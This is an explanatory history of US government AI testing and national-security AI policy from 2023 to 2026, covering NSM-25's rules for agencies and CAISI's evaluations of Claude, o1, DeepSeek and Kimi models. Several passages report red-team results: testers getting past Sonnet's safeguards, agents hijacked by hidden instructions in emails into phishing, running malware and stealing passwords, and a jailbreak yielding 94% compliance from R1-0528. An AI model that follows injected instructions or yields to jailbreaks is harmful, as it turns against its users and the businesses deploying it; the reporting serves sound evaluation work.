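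Biden had ordered something of that kind in the same section. Anyone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic code needs synthetic DNA or RNA, and commercial suppliers make both to order. The White House science office had 180 days to create a framework for suppliers to screen orders and customers. Agencies that fund life sciences research would then require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. The Department of Homeland Security was to test the screening and report on it every year.

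The science office issued the framework in April 2024. It affected suppliers only through their customers' grants, so a supplier could ignore it and keep selling to buyers with private money. Screening still has an advantage over testing chatbots, because it happens at a step that a would-be attacker has to go through, whichever model gave the advice.

The Pentagon had 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on how AI could increase or reduce biological risks. Biden also asked whether the government's own data on pathogens posed a risk, since developers could use it to train biological models. He gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, chemical, biological or other threats.

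### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

Section 4.2 gave the government documents about models but no access to the models themselves. The government gained access through agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) announced on 29 August 2024. The institute would test the companies' major new models and work with them on ways to measure and reduce risks. It also planned to give them feedback together with the UK AI Safety Institute.

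The testing agreements gave the government access to models but no power to compel companies. A company could stop cooperating with the tests, whereas the reporting duty was a requirement based on a statute. The agreements were probably still more useful, because a developer writes its own report and chooses which tests to run, while government testers with access can ask questions that the developer has not thought of or would prefer to avoid. Google, Meta and xAI had no such agreement in 2024.

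### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Anthropic released an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, less than eight weeks after the announcement. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms that the American and British institutes tested the model before its release. The institutes published a summary titled *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and a longer technical report on 19 November, four weeks after the release.

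Although the exercise was called joint, each institute ran its own tests, which the British institute described as "separate but complementary", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Between them they examined biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. They included software development because a model that can do AI research might help someone build a more dangerous model. The institutes published only the American results for biology.

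To test the safeguards, the American team tried to get Sonnet to answer requests that it should refuse. The team developed a second language model to judge the answers (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). An automatic judge can mark far more answers than a panel of people could, but it can also make mistakes, such as counting a vague or useless reply as a dangerous one. The reliability of the results therefore depends on the judge's accuracy.

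The American testers got past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases using methods that were already public. The model could also match human experts at some biology research tasks when it had bioinformatics tools, which is software for analysing genes and proteins. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI regulation, called the results in both areas "significant shortcomings" in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*.

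That is a fair description of the safeguards, since every forbidden answer is direct evidence of a fault. The biology result is harder to interpret. Analysing a protein helps in designing both vaccines and toxins, and skill at it is little evidence of whether a novice could produce and spread a pathogen. Only an uplift trial would come close to answering that. But the two results together are more worrying than either alone, because weak safeguards matter most in a model that can give dangerous help.

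OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. It was one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The institutes again published a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, along with a technical report. The technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) lists three areas of testing, which are biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. It no longer lists safeguards, which had produced the clearest finding about Sonnet. In US AISI's cyber exercises, o1 solved more problems than the earlier models it was compared with, and its clearest gains were in cryptography.

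The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources, so the results are better read as a minimum of what each model could do. They also tested "a version" of o1, which may not have been identical to the one released to the public. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the company's safety report, mentions the two governments' tests but leaves out the results.

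Neither institute could have stopped a release. It is also unclear whether the tests changed anything in the two models.

### The testing tasks in NSM-25

On 24 October 2024, two days after the new Sonnet came out, Biden signed NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). The memorandum is better known for its rules on agencies' own use of AI, but section 3.3 also divided the testing of commercial models among agencies. The AI Safety Institute would lead the unclassified tests, and agencies with secret knowledge of weapons or hacking would run the classified ones.

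| Risk | Agency in charge | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological, chemical and autonomous behaviour (unclassified) | AI Safety Institute | Seek to test at least two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 |
| Cyber (classified) | NSA, through its AI Security Center | Develop rapid tests of how far models could speed up cyberattacks | 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly its National Nuclear Security Administration | Seek to develop rapid tests, both classified and unclassified | 21 February 2025 |
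| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Complete initial evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model | 22 April 2025 |
| Chemical and biological (classified) | Energy Department, Department of Homeland Security and AI Safety Institute | Write a roadmap for future tests | 22 May 2025 |
| Chemical and biological (classified) | Energy Department | Set up a pilot project with facilities for testing | 21 July 2025 |

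The nuclear instructions were the most detailed. The Energy Department was to build automatic tests, give human red-teamers a way to question the models, and set up the legal and technical means to move a company's model into its facilities quickly and securely. It would test each model largely as it arrived. Where appropriate, it would also retrain the model to perform better and test it again, to find out what a capable thief could make it do.

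Classified testing for chemical and biological weapons was at an earlier stage, although biology had been the main concern of section 4.4 a year before. Biden asked for a roadmap and a pilot project but set no date for a first test. To test whether a model can help design a pathogen, a government has to give it problems in designing pathogens, and a rival could mistake that for a weapons programme. Biden therefore told the agencies to include safeguards so that nobody would misconstrue the tests as the development of offensive capability. The AI Safety Institute's unclassified tests were supposed to cover the same risks in the meantime.

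All agencies had to share the results of any AI safety tests with the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If officials concluded that someone could use a model to harm public safety significantly, the institute would tell the developer and recommend what to do, but the developer could refuse. The task of testing two models was also "subject to private sector cooperation".

The AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department each had to send the President an annual report through the national security adviser, the first by 21 July 2025. The institute had to summarise all its test findings, say whether the models had needed fixes and whether the fixes worked, and judge whether the testing methods were good enough. The Energy Department had to report in the same way on nuclear and radiological risk, and also say whether anything was necessary to stop models from disclosing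 nuclear secrets. Biden did not require either agency to publish its report.

To coordinate the work, the AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce in November 2024 called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. The institute chaired it, and the members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce helped fill a gap in expertise, since a civilian standards agency has few experts in nuclear or biological weapons. It had two months to work before the administration changed.

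### What was complete by January 2025

None of the testing deadlines in NSM-25 had arrived when Biden left office on 20 January 2025; the earliest was a month away. The institute had begun work on the requirement to test two models. Its test of o1 clearly counted if at least part of it took place after 24 October 2024, but the institute tested Sonnet before the memorandum existed, so on a strict reading it still had to test one more model.

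Under Executive Order 14110, the Department of Homeland Security had delivered its CBRN report, the White House science office had issued the framework for DNA suppliers, and NIST had published a companion to its risk-management guidance for generative AI. NIST's guidance on managing the risk of misuse was still a draft, and the Commerce Department had not issued a final rule on companies' reports. The National Academies did not publish their study of AI and biology until March 2025.

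President Trump's revocation of the order ended the reporting duty but left NSM-25 and the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in force. The NSA and the Energy Department formally still had to meet their February deadlines. Neither has published an account of whether it did.

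## October 2024: the rules for agencies in National Security Memorandum 25

President Biden signed NSM-25 on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the presidential election. It assigned the testing of commercial models and set the first government-wide rules on how defence and intelligence agencies could use AI themselves. Most of the detail was in a companion document released the same day, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024).

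Biden had called for the memorandum a year earlier, in Executive Order 14110. OMB's rules for ordinary government AI, then known as M-24-10, did not cover national security systems, so those systems needed their own. According to the legal website Lawfare, officials had 270 days to produce a draft, so it was due in late July 2024. That month, a group of civil society organisations set out what they wanted in an open letter, available on the website of the Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute. They warned that many security programmes had never been meaningfully tested to see whether they worked, even before AI became widespread.

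Biden only outlined the rules in section 4.2 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Deputies Committee, a White House group of second-ranking officials from the national security departments, approved the Framework and could revise it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, welcomed this arrangement in Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, a collection of experts' reactions, because officials could update the Framework more easily than the memorandum. The arrangement also made it just as easy for officials to weaken the Framework.

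The rules applied to AI used as a component of a national security system in any agency that ran one, including the intelligence agencies. The Executive Office of the President, whose staff supervised the rules, was exempt. Agencies could do basic research, assess a product before buying it and run controlled tests without applying the Framework. AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons stayed under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

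### The nine prohibited uses

Agencies could not use AI "with the intent or purpose to" do any of the following:

1. profile, target or track people solely because they exercise legal rights such as free speech, association or assembly;
2. unlawfully suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer;
3. unlawfully disadvantage someone because of ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion;
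4. work out a person's emotional state from data about them, unless there is a lawful and justified reason, such as supporting the health of government staff who have consented;
5. infer someone's religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or politics from biometric data alone, such as an image of the face;
6. estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike, unless the AI has passed rigorous testing for that purpose and trained staff oversee the estimates;
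7. make the final decision on a person's immigration status, including asylum and entry to the country;
8. circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning readers of that fact;
9. remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a President's decisions on nuclear weapons.

Agencies could not get a waiver for any of these uses, as Liang (2024) pointed out in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, written for the Arms Control Association. But most of the bans were qualified. The second and third covered only what was already unlawful. The fourth and sixth allowed the activity under certain conditions. The first, fifth and eighth were limited by the word "solely", and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center objected to that word in the first ban. They argued in Just Security that an agency that wants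 to watch a protester can usually find a second reason, and Toomey added that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had long got around similar limits in that way.

The ban on AI making final immigration decisions was firmer, but an officer could have complied with its wording by approving whatever the software recommended. The phrase "intent or purpose" meant that a system with discriminatory results was prohibited only if someone had intended them. Agencies had to address unintended bias under the rules for high-impact AI.

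### What counted as high-impact

A use of AI was high-impact if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could seriously endanger people's safety, privacy, civil liberties, or civil or human rights. Serious risks to national security, democratic values or international norms counted too. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against this definition. To make the check easier, the White House listed activities that it presumed to be high-impact whenever AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome:

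- tracking or identifying people in real time from biometric data alone, for military or police action;
- classifying someone as a terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, where this could affect their safety, liberty, job, immigration status or constitutional rights;
- determining someone's immigration status;
- activities that OMB had listed in an appendix to M-24-10, if they took place in the United States, affected US persons (mainly citizens and permanent residents) or had a bearing on immigration;
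- work on sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that could unintentionally become usable as weapons;
- operating malicious software designed to let AI rewrite code in risky ways without human oversight, spread by itself, or damage critical infrastructure;
- using AI as the only means of producing finished intelligence analysis.

Some activities appear in both lists because the amount of human involvement decides which rule applies. For example, using software to recommend refusing an asylum claim is high-impact, but letting the software refuse the claim itself is prohibited. The entry on malicious software also shows that the administration let agencies use cyber weapons run by AI if they followed the minimum practices.

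OMB's appendix covered tools such as facial recognition and social media monitoring, according to Patel. This entry would not have applied to an agency that monitored only foreigners' posts abroad, though the general definition might have. Vought's memorandum replaced M-24-10 in April 2025, so the Framework's list referred to an outdated appendix.

### Uses that affected federal staff

A separate category covered AI that served as "a significant basis" for decisions with serious effects on service members, civilian employees or people with a job offer from an agency. These decisions included hiring, pay, promotion, demotion, dismissal, performance ratings and medical diagnoses. "A significant basis" is a lower threshold than "a principal basis", so software that played a supporting part in a dismissal could be covered.

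In these cases, agencies had to follow all the practices for high-impact AI and some additional ones. They had to consult the workforce and, where appropriate, obtain consent. They also had to tell people when AI had informed a decision against them, such as a refusal of access to classified information, and give them a way to appeal to a human where practicable. People outside the government, such as travellers put on a watchlist with the help of AI, got none of these extra protections.

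### The minimum practices

From 22 April 2025, 180 days after the Framework came out, agencies had to complete several steps before they could start using a high-impact AI system or keep using one already in service.

The rules began by requiring a written risk and impact assessment. The agency had to state what the AI was for, show that it suited the task better than the alternatives, and describe how it might fail. It also had to examine the data behind the system. If a supplier would not share the training data, the agency needed at least a description of the data's origin and quality. An agency could not use the AI if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks.

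The agency then had to test the system in a realistic context. If the tests did not confirm that the system worked as intended and that its safeguards reduced the risks sufficiently, the agency could not use it. The White House encouraged small pilots before a wider release. Where practicable, someone who had not helped develop the system also had to evaluate it. That reviewer could be the agency's own chief AI officer, so the review did not have to be independent of the agency.

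Agencies had to check, where relevant, whether accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups, and they had to reduce anything that might cause unlawful discrimination. The Framework set no maximum difference or minimum accuracy, which left agencies to decide what was good enough for tasks as different as translating documents and identifying suspects.

Operators needed training on the particular system, including its limits and how it was likely to fail. Agencies also had to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over one's own judgement. For each decision that relied on AI, the agency had to make clear who was accountable and when to refer the decision to senior leaders. DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which experts annotated the memorandum, called for clearer guidelines on balancing AI with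 human oversight. The Framework set no minimum time for review, so an officer could review every recommendation but have only seconds for each.

After launching an AI system, agencies had to keep testing and monitoring it, share the results with its operators, and have people periodically review whether circumstances had changed. They also had to give staff a protected way to report unsafe or prohibited uses.

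### Chief AI officers and waivers

Each agency had until 23 December 2024 to appoint a chief AI officer, if it did not have one, and to set up an AI governance board, normally chaired by that officer. The officer oversaw compliance and kept a yearly inventory of high-impact uses, listing the purpose, benefits and risks of each. The officer also had to remove barriers to AI and promote its benefits within the agency, which is awkward because the officer could also exempt colleagues from the safety rules.

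The officer could waive one or more of the minimum practices for a specific system after consulting the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials. This was allowed only if following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. A waiver lasted up to a year and was renewable. The officer had to justify it in writing, could not delegate the decision, and had to review it if circumstances changed significantly.

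| Report | Written by | Sent to | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each waiver granted or revoked | Chief AI officer | Agency leadership at once; department head and national security adviser within three days | Not required |
| Number of waivers, in total and still active | Department heads | The public, yearly | Yes |
| Scope of and reasons for all waivers | Civil liberties and privacy officers | Recipients of their yearly reports | As far as secrecy allowed |
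| Inventory of high-impact uses | Agencies | National security adviser, yearly | Not required |
| Oversight of AI | Civil liberties and privacy officers | At least the agency head, yearly | As far as secrecy allowed |
| All work under NSM-25 | Seven departments and offices | The President, yearly from July 2025 | Not required |

### A worked example: ranking people for surveillance

Suppose a counterterrorism unit at the FBI has unresolved tips about 20,000 people. It wants software that ranks them by how likely they are to be planning an attack, so that agents can decide whom to watch first.

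The software would support intelligence work, so it would form part of a national security system and the Framework would apply. The unit would first check the list of prohibited uses. The software would be banned if it scored people only on the protests they attended, but probably not if it also used travel records, because the prohibition includes the word "solely".

The software would still be high-impact, since it would help classify people as suspected terrorists. It would be high-impact even though agents make the final choice, because its ranking significantly influences whom they choose.

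In its assessment, the unit would have to compare the software with an alternative, such as experienced agents sorting the same tips. It could test both on old tips whose outcomes it already knows. If 20 of the 20,000 people were real threats, and the software flagged 90% of them and 1% of everyone else, it would flag 18 real threats and about 200 innocent people. Only about 8% of those flagged would be real threats. If the figure for agents working alone were 2%, the unit could argue that the software was four times better. The agency would have to judge whether that justified putting 200 innocent people under suspicion.

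The unit would also have to check for bias. If 60 of the 200 innocent people belonged to a minority that made up a tenth of the list, the false-alarm rate would be 3% for that minority and about 0.8% for everyone else. The unit would have to look for the cause of this difference and reduce it, perhaps by removing data that reflected past over-policing.

But the FBI might not have recorded everyone's ethnicity or religion. The unit could then ask for a waiver of the bias check, arguing that collecting this information would itself invade privacy. It might also argue that a delay of several months would impede critical operations. The chief AI officer would have to consult others, such as the civil liberties officer, but could grant the waiver over their objections. The unit would still have to follow every other practice and get a warrant wherever the law required one.

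The national security adviser would learn of the waiver within three days. The Justice Department, which oversees the FBI, would eventually report one more waiver publicly. The 200 innocent people would probably never learn of it.

### Secrecy and self-policing

Civil liberties groups mostly objected to how agencies would enforce the rules. The ACLU complained that agencies could "police themselves" (ABC News, *New rules for US national security agencies balance AI's promise*), and the Center for Democracy & Technology made the same criticism (Miller, 2024, *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups*). Toomey noted that neither document mentioned the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. He also criticised the lack of notice and redress for people harmed by AI. Patel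 added that outsiders could not tell which programmes came under the Framework and which under OMB's rules.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor who had worked as a lawyer in Biden's White House, called national security AI a "double black box" because nobody can fully explain the algorithms and the public cannot see the operations that use them. She credited the administration with taking the problem seriously, but noted in Just Security that NSM-25 required reports to the President and the national security adviser and none to Congress.

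Venkatasubramanian was sceptical that security agencies would use AI responsibly, but thought the two documents went well beyond what the law required. Biden had also told departments to publish their own AI guidance where feasible and to ensure adequate whistleblower protections. Deeks's point about Congress is slightly too strong given the Framework, because the civil liberties officers' yearly reports had to include details of waivers, and a 2007 law requires those reports to go to congressional committees.

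Patel doubted that these reports would contain much. She wrote that similar ones had often been "sanitized", and that the oversight offices at the Department of Homeland Security had repeatedly failed to stop abuses such as religious profiling and the compiling of intelligence reports on journalists. The Framework let civil liberties officers investigate and report, but not stop a system, and Patel's experience is a good reason to doubt that internal oversight would have been enough.

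Matthew Guariglia, a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, was still critical of NSM-25 in June 2026. He discussed it under the heading "Supercharging Surveillance" in written testimony for a hearing (Guariglia, 2026).

### Waivers

Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, saw a conflict of interest in letting intelligence agencies oversee their own waivers and evaluate their own work. She wanted a mandatory external oversight board. Deeks proposed that the National Security Council lead a review of high-impact operations across agencies, and that waivers be hard for agencies to obtain.

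Biden allowed waivers because agencies had to balance risk against the need to "preserve and advance critical agency missions". Some flexibility is reasonable, since an agency that finds a hostage's phone signal cannot wait for a demographic study. The one-year limit and the ban on delegation also made waivers harder to grant routinely. But "unacceptable impediment" is a loose standard, and the officer who applied it was also responsible for speeding up AI adoption. Deeks's proposal would have disclosed that judgement to people outside the agency without making it public.

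### Delay

Other critics worried that the rules would slow agencies down. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in Just Security that China would not respect American limits, and wanted officials to keep reviewing the lists so that the restrictions did not unduly limit useful AI. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security called the memorandum "a heavy lift" for agencies in Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024). The Trump administration rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and encouraged dangerous dependence on single suppliers.

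Biden's officials had argued from the start that clear rules would help agencies adopt AI faster. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), the speech presenting the memorandum, Biden's national security adviser said that "uncertainty breeds caution" and compared the rules to early railway safety standards, which let trains run faster. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), an unnamed official said that staff experiment less when nobody has told them what they may do.

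Both effects are plausible. A clear list of banned uses helps an analyst who is unsure whether a tool is allowed, but a written assessment, a realistic test and an evaluation all take time. The practices covered only high-impact uses and uses affecting staff, so they would usually not have applied to a tool for scheduling aircraft maintenance. The complaint about "ideological mandates" fits parts of the text, since chief AI officers had to "promote equity and inclusion" within their agencies' AI governance. The complaint about suppliers is harder to connect to the Framework, which did not tell agencies to rely on one company.

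### What is known of compliance

Most of NSM-25's deadlines came after President Biden, who signed it, had left office. Agencies had to appoint chief AI officers and form their boards in December 2024, but the minimum practices and the departments' own guidance were not due until 22 April 2025, three months into President Trump's term. The first yearly reports to the President followed in July. The reports and the inventories therefore went to officials in the Trump administration, which later called the memorandum a burden.

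The clearest public records come from the intelligence agencies. On the day Biden signed NSM-25, they had interim guidance on buying and using foundation models. According to the summary in AGORA's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance Regarding the Acquisition and Use* (2024), agencies had to acquire the models lawfully, protect information about US persons and regularly review the effects on privacy.

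ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a standing directive for the intelligence community, dates from 17 January 2025, three days before Biden left office. It made the chief AI officer in each intelligence agency responsible for coordinating that agency's AI work, and created a council of these officers to discuss risk management and other matters. This largely matches the structure Biden had asked for. The new administration kept the directive but amended it to reflect President Trump's orders of 20 January on diversity programmes, gender and the repeal of Biden's policies. ODNI described the changes as technical.

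These documents show that the intelligence agencies set up posts, a council and procedures, but not whether anyone rejected a system after a bad test or how often officers granted waivers. Even if the agencies had complied fully, the public would have had little to examine, because the inventories went to the national security adviser and agencies could publish waiver totals without naming the systems involved or the practices they had skipped.

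The Framework lost its legal basis when President Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. EPIC, a privacy group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the replacement came with no comparable framework.

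## 2025: repeal, a renamed testing centre and tests of released models

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, ending the reporting duty for developers of large models. Work that agencies had already completed stayed in place until it was replaced. OMB's memorandum M-24-10, for example, continued to bind civilian agencies until April.

Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. They were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days and gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10.

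### NSM-25 after the change of government

In Executive Order 14148, Trump revoked Biden's AI order and told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda, including NSM-25, and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. The review under Executive Order 14179 arguably covered NSM-25 too, because Biden had called for the memorandum in the revoked order. The 45 days ended on 6 March 2025 without a public decision on NSM-25, which stayed in force until June 2026.

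Agencies have published very little about how they treated NSM-25 in the meantime. The best evidence concerns the testing of commercial models. In NSM-25, Biden had made the AI Safety Institute the government's primary point of contact with developers for voluntary tests. The Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025 and gave it nearly the same role in nearly the same words. That part of NSM-25 seems to have survived in practice, though the department presented it as its own policy.

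The evidence is weaker for the rules on agencies' own use of AI. ODNI amended its AI directive to fit Trump's orders but did not withdraw it, while OMB left NSM-25 off its list of policies for national security systems. In mid-2025, security agencies were therefore working under a memorandum that the White House had marked for review but neither endorsed nor rescinded. Some agencies probably followed it while others waited, but the inventories and waiver records that could confirm this are not public.

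### M-25-21 and "high-impact" AI

OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. The new memorandum combined M-24-10's separate categories for AI that affected people's rights and AI that affected their safety into a single category, "high-impact" AI. The White House later used this category as a model for defence and intelligence agencies in NSPM-11.

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

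- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and similar programmes;
- access to critical government services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information.

Software that largely decides whether a veteran receives a benefit is high-impact, while a chatbot that drafts press releases usually isn't. OMB also listed uses it presumed to be high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular system with a listed use does not meet the definition.

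Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to adopt seven practices for these systems. They had to test a system before use, write an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and a way for people to appeal, and take account of feedback from users and the public. Small pilots were exempt under certain conditions. A chief AI officer could waive a practice on much the same grounds as in the Framework under NSM-25.

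The civilian rules were stricter than the Framework on appeals, which the Framework offered only to federal staff and job candidates. But OMB dropped M-24-10's specific duties to assess AI's effects on equity and to reduce algorithmic discrimination. Agencies still had to obey civil rights law and consider effects on civil rights in their assessments, but OMB no longer separately instructed them to look for unequal results that might be lawful.

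### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. It remained part of NIST (NIST, 2025). SSTI, an organisation that follows science policy, reported at the time that under its new mandate CAISI would continue to write guidelines, make voluntary agreements with developers and help industry develop voluntary standards.

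NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current mandate, which is to lead unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NSM-25 had also called for tests of autonomous behaviour, meaning what a model might do without human direction. The current mandate neither mentions nor forbids these tests, but its focus on demonstrable risks gives the centre less reason to spend money on a danger that people still dispute.

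Two new tasks changed the centre's character more than removing "safety" from its name did. It now assesses "adversary" AI, including how widely people use it, whether it contains backdoors (hidden ways to make it misbehave) and how it spreads foreign influence. It also represents the United States abroad in opposing foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome. The same small organisation therefore both promotes American AI and publishes comparisons of American and Chinese models.

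In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the survival of the institute's core mission under a new name. That was a fair reading of the testing work, since CAISI continued the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, signed others in May 2026, and still runs joint tests with the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

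Its management has been less stable. Director Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. The article added that Lutnick had invited two White House officials six months earlier to help manage the centre.

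In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI became CAISSI, having published all its evaluations of Chinese models up to that September under its old name.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan recommended that CAISI lead tests of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also recommended that CAISI and the security agencies build and update these tests, and that agencies recruit leading AI researchers to do the work.

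CAISI was also instructed to look for security flaws, backdoors and malign influence in adversaries' AI, particularly in critical infrastructure, and to compare American and foreign capabilities. In a section on free speech, the White House asked it to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate.

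The plan listed all of these as "recommended policy actions". It created no duty for companies and did not require anyone to test a model before release. Chinese models were also the easiest to examine without a company's cooperation, because the leading Chinese developers usually publish their models' weights.

### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking, 2025

CAISI published its evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) on 30 September 2025. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The gap was largest in cybersecurity and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

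The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In a hijacking test, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task) is given material to read, such as an email, that contains an attacker's hidden instructions. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

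CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's training to refuse. When it was used, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Hijacking is a risk for a business that lets an agent read its email, while a jailbreak mainly helps a user who wants to do harm.

The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. This result is useful to a school or newspaper choosing a chatbot, but it isn't evidence about attacks or weapons. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, and that downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

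Lutnick said that the report showed American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The numbers support a narrower claim. People who use DeepSeek's models as agents run a greater risk of hijacking, but weaker performance does not make a model dangerous, and the growth in downloads suggests that many developers found DeepSeek good enough.

CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The scores were more mixed than that suggests. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, Kimi scored 50.5%, against 36.7% for V3.1 and 65.6% for GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi and V3.1 both scored 40.0%, against 73.5% for GPT-5. Kimi beat GPT-5 on one mathematics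 contest, with 93.1% against 91.8%.

Kimi's answers were more censored in Chinese than in English. They agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier DeepSeek results. A month after its release, Kimi had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point.

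### Measuring the gap: DeepSeek V4 Pro

In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro of 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from school testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who answered questions of different difficulty. CAISI gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is then

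p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. CAISI then puts ability on a scale where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success.

DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 13 times as high, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time. CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

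| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Research and olympiad science (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Contest mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

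DeepSeek V4 was close to the American models in science and mathematics but far behind in hacking, programming and abstract reasoning. CAISI gave these five subjects equal weight when it calculated the overall lag, and a different weighting would have produced a different figure. The hacking score is more relevant to cyberattacks than the overall lag, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's 32% from only a sample of the tasks.

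DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. One explanation is that developers choose benchmarks on which their models do well, or train on material that resembles the questions. A government centre that wants to show an American lead could likewise choose tests on which the rival does badly. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also included two that were less likely to have leaked into training data, PortBench and a restricted set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. But outsiders cannot check whether the private questions are fair, so they have to take CAISI's word for it.

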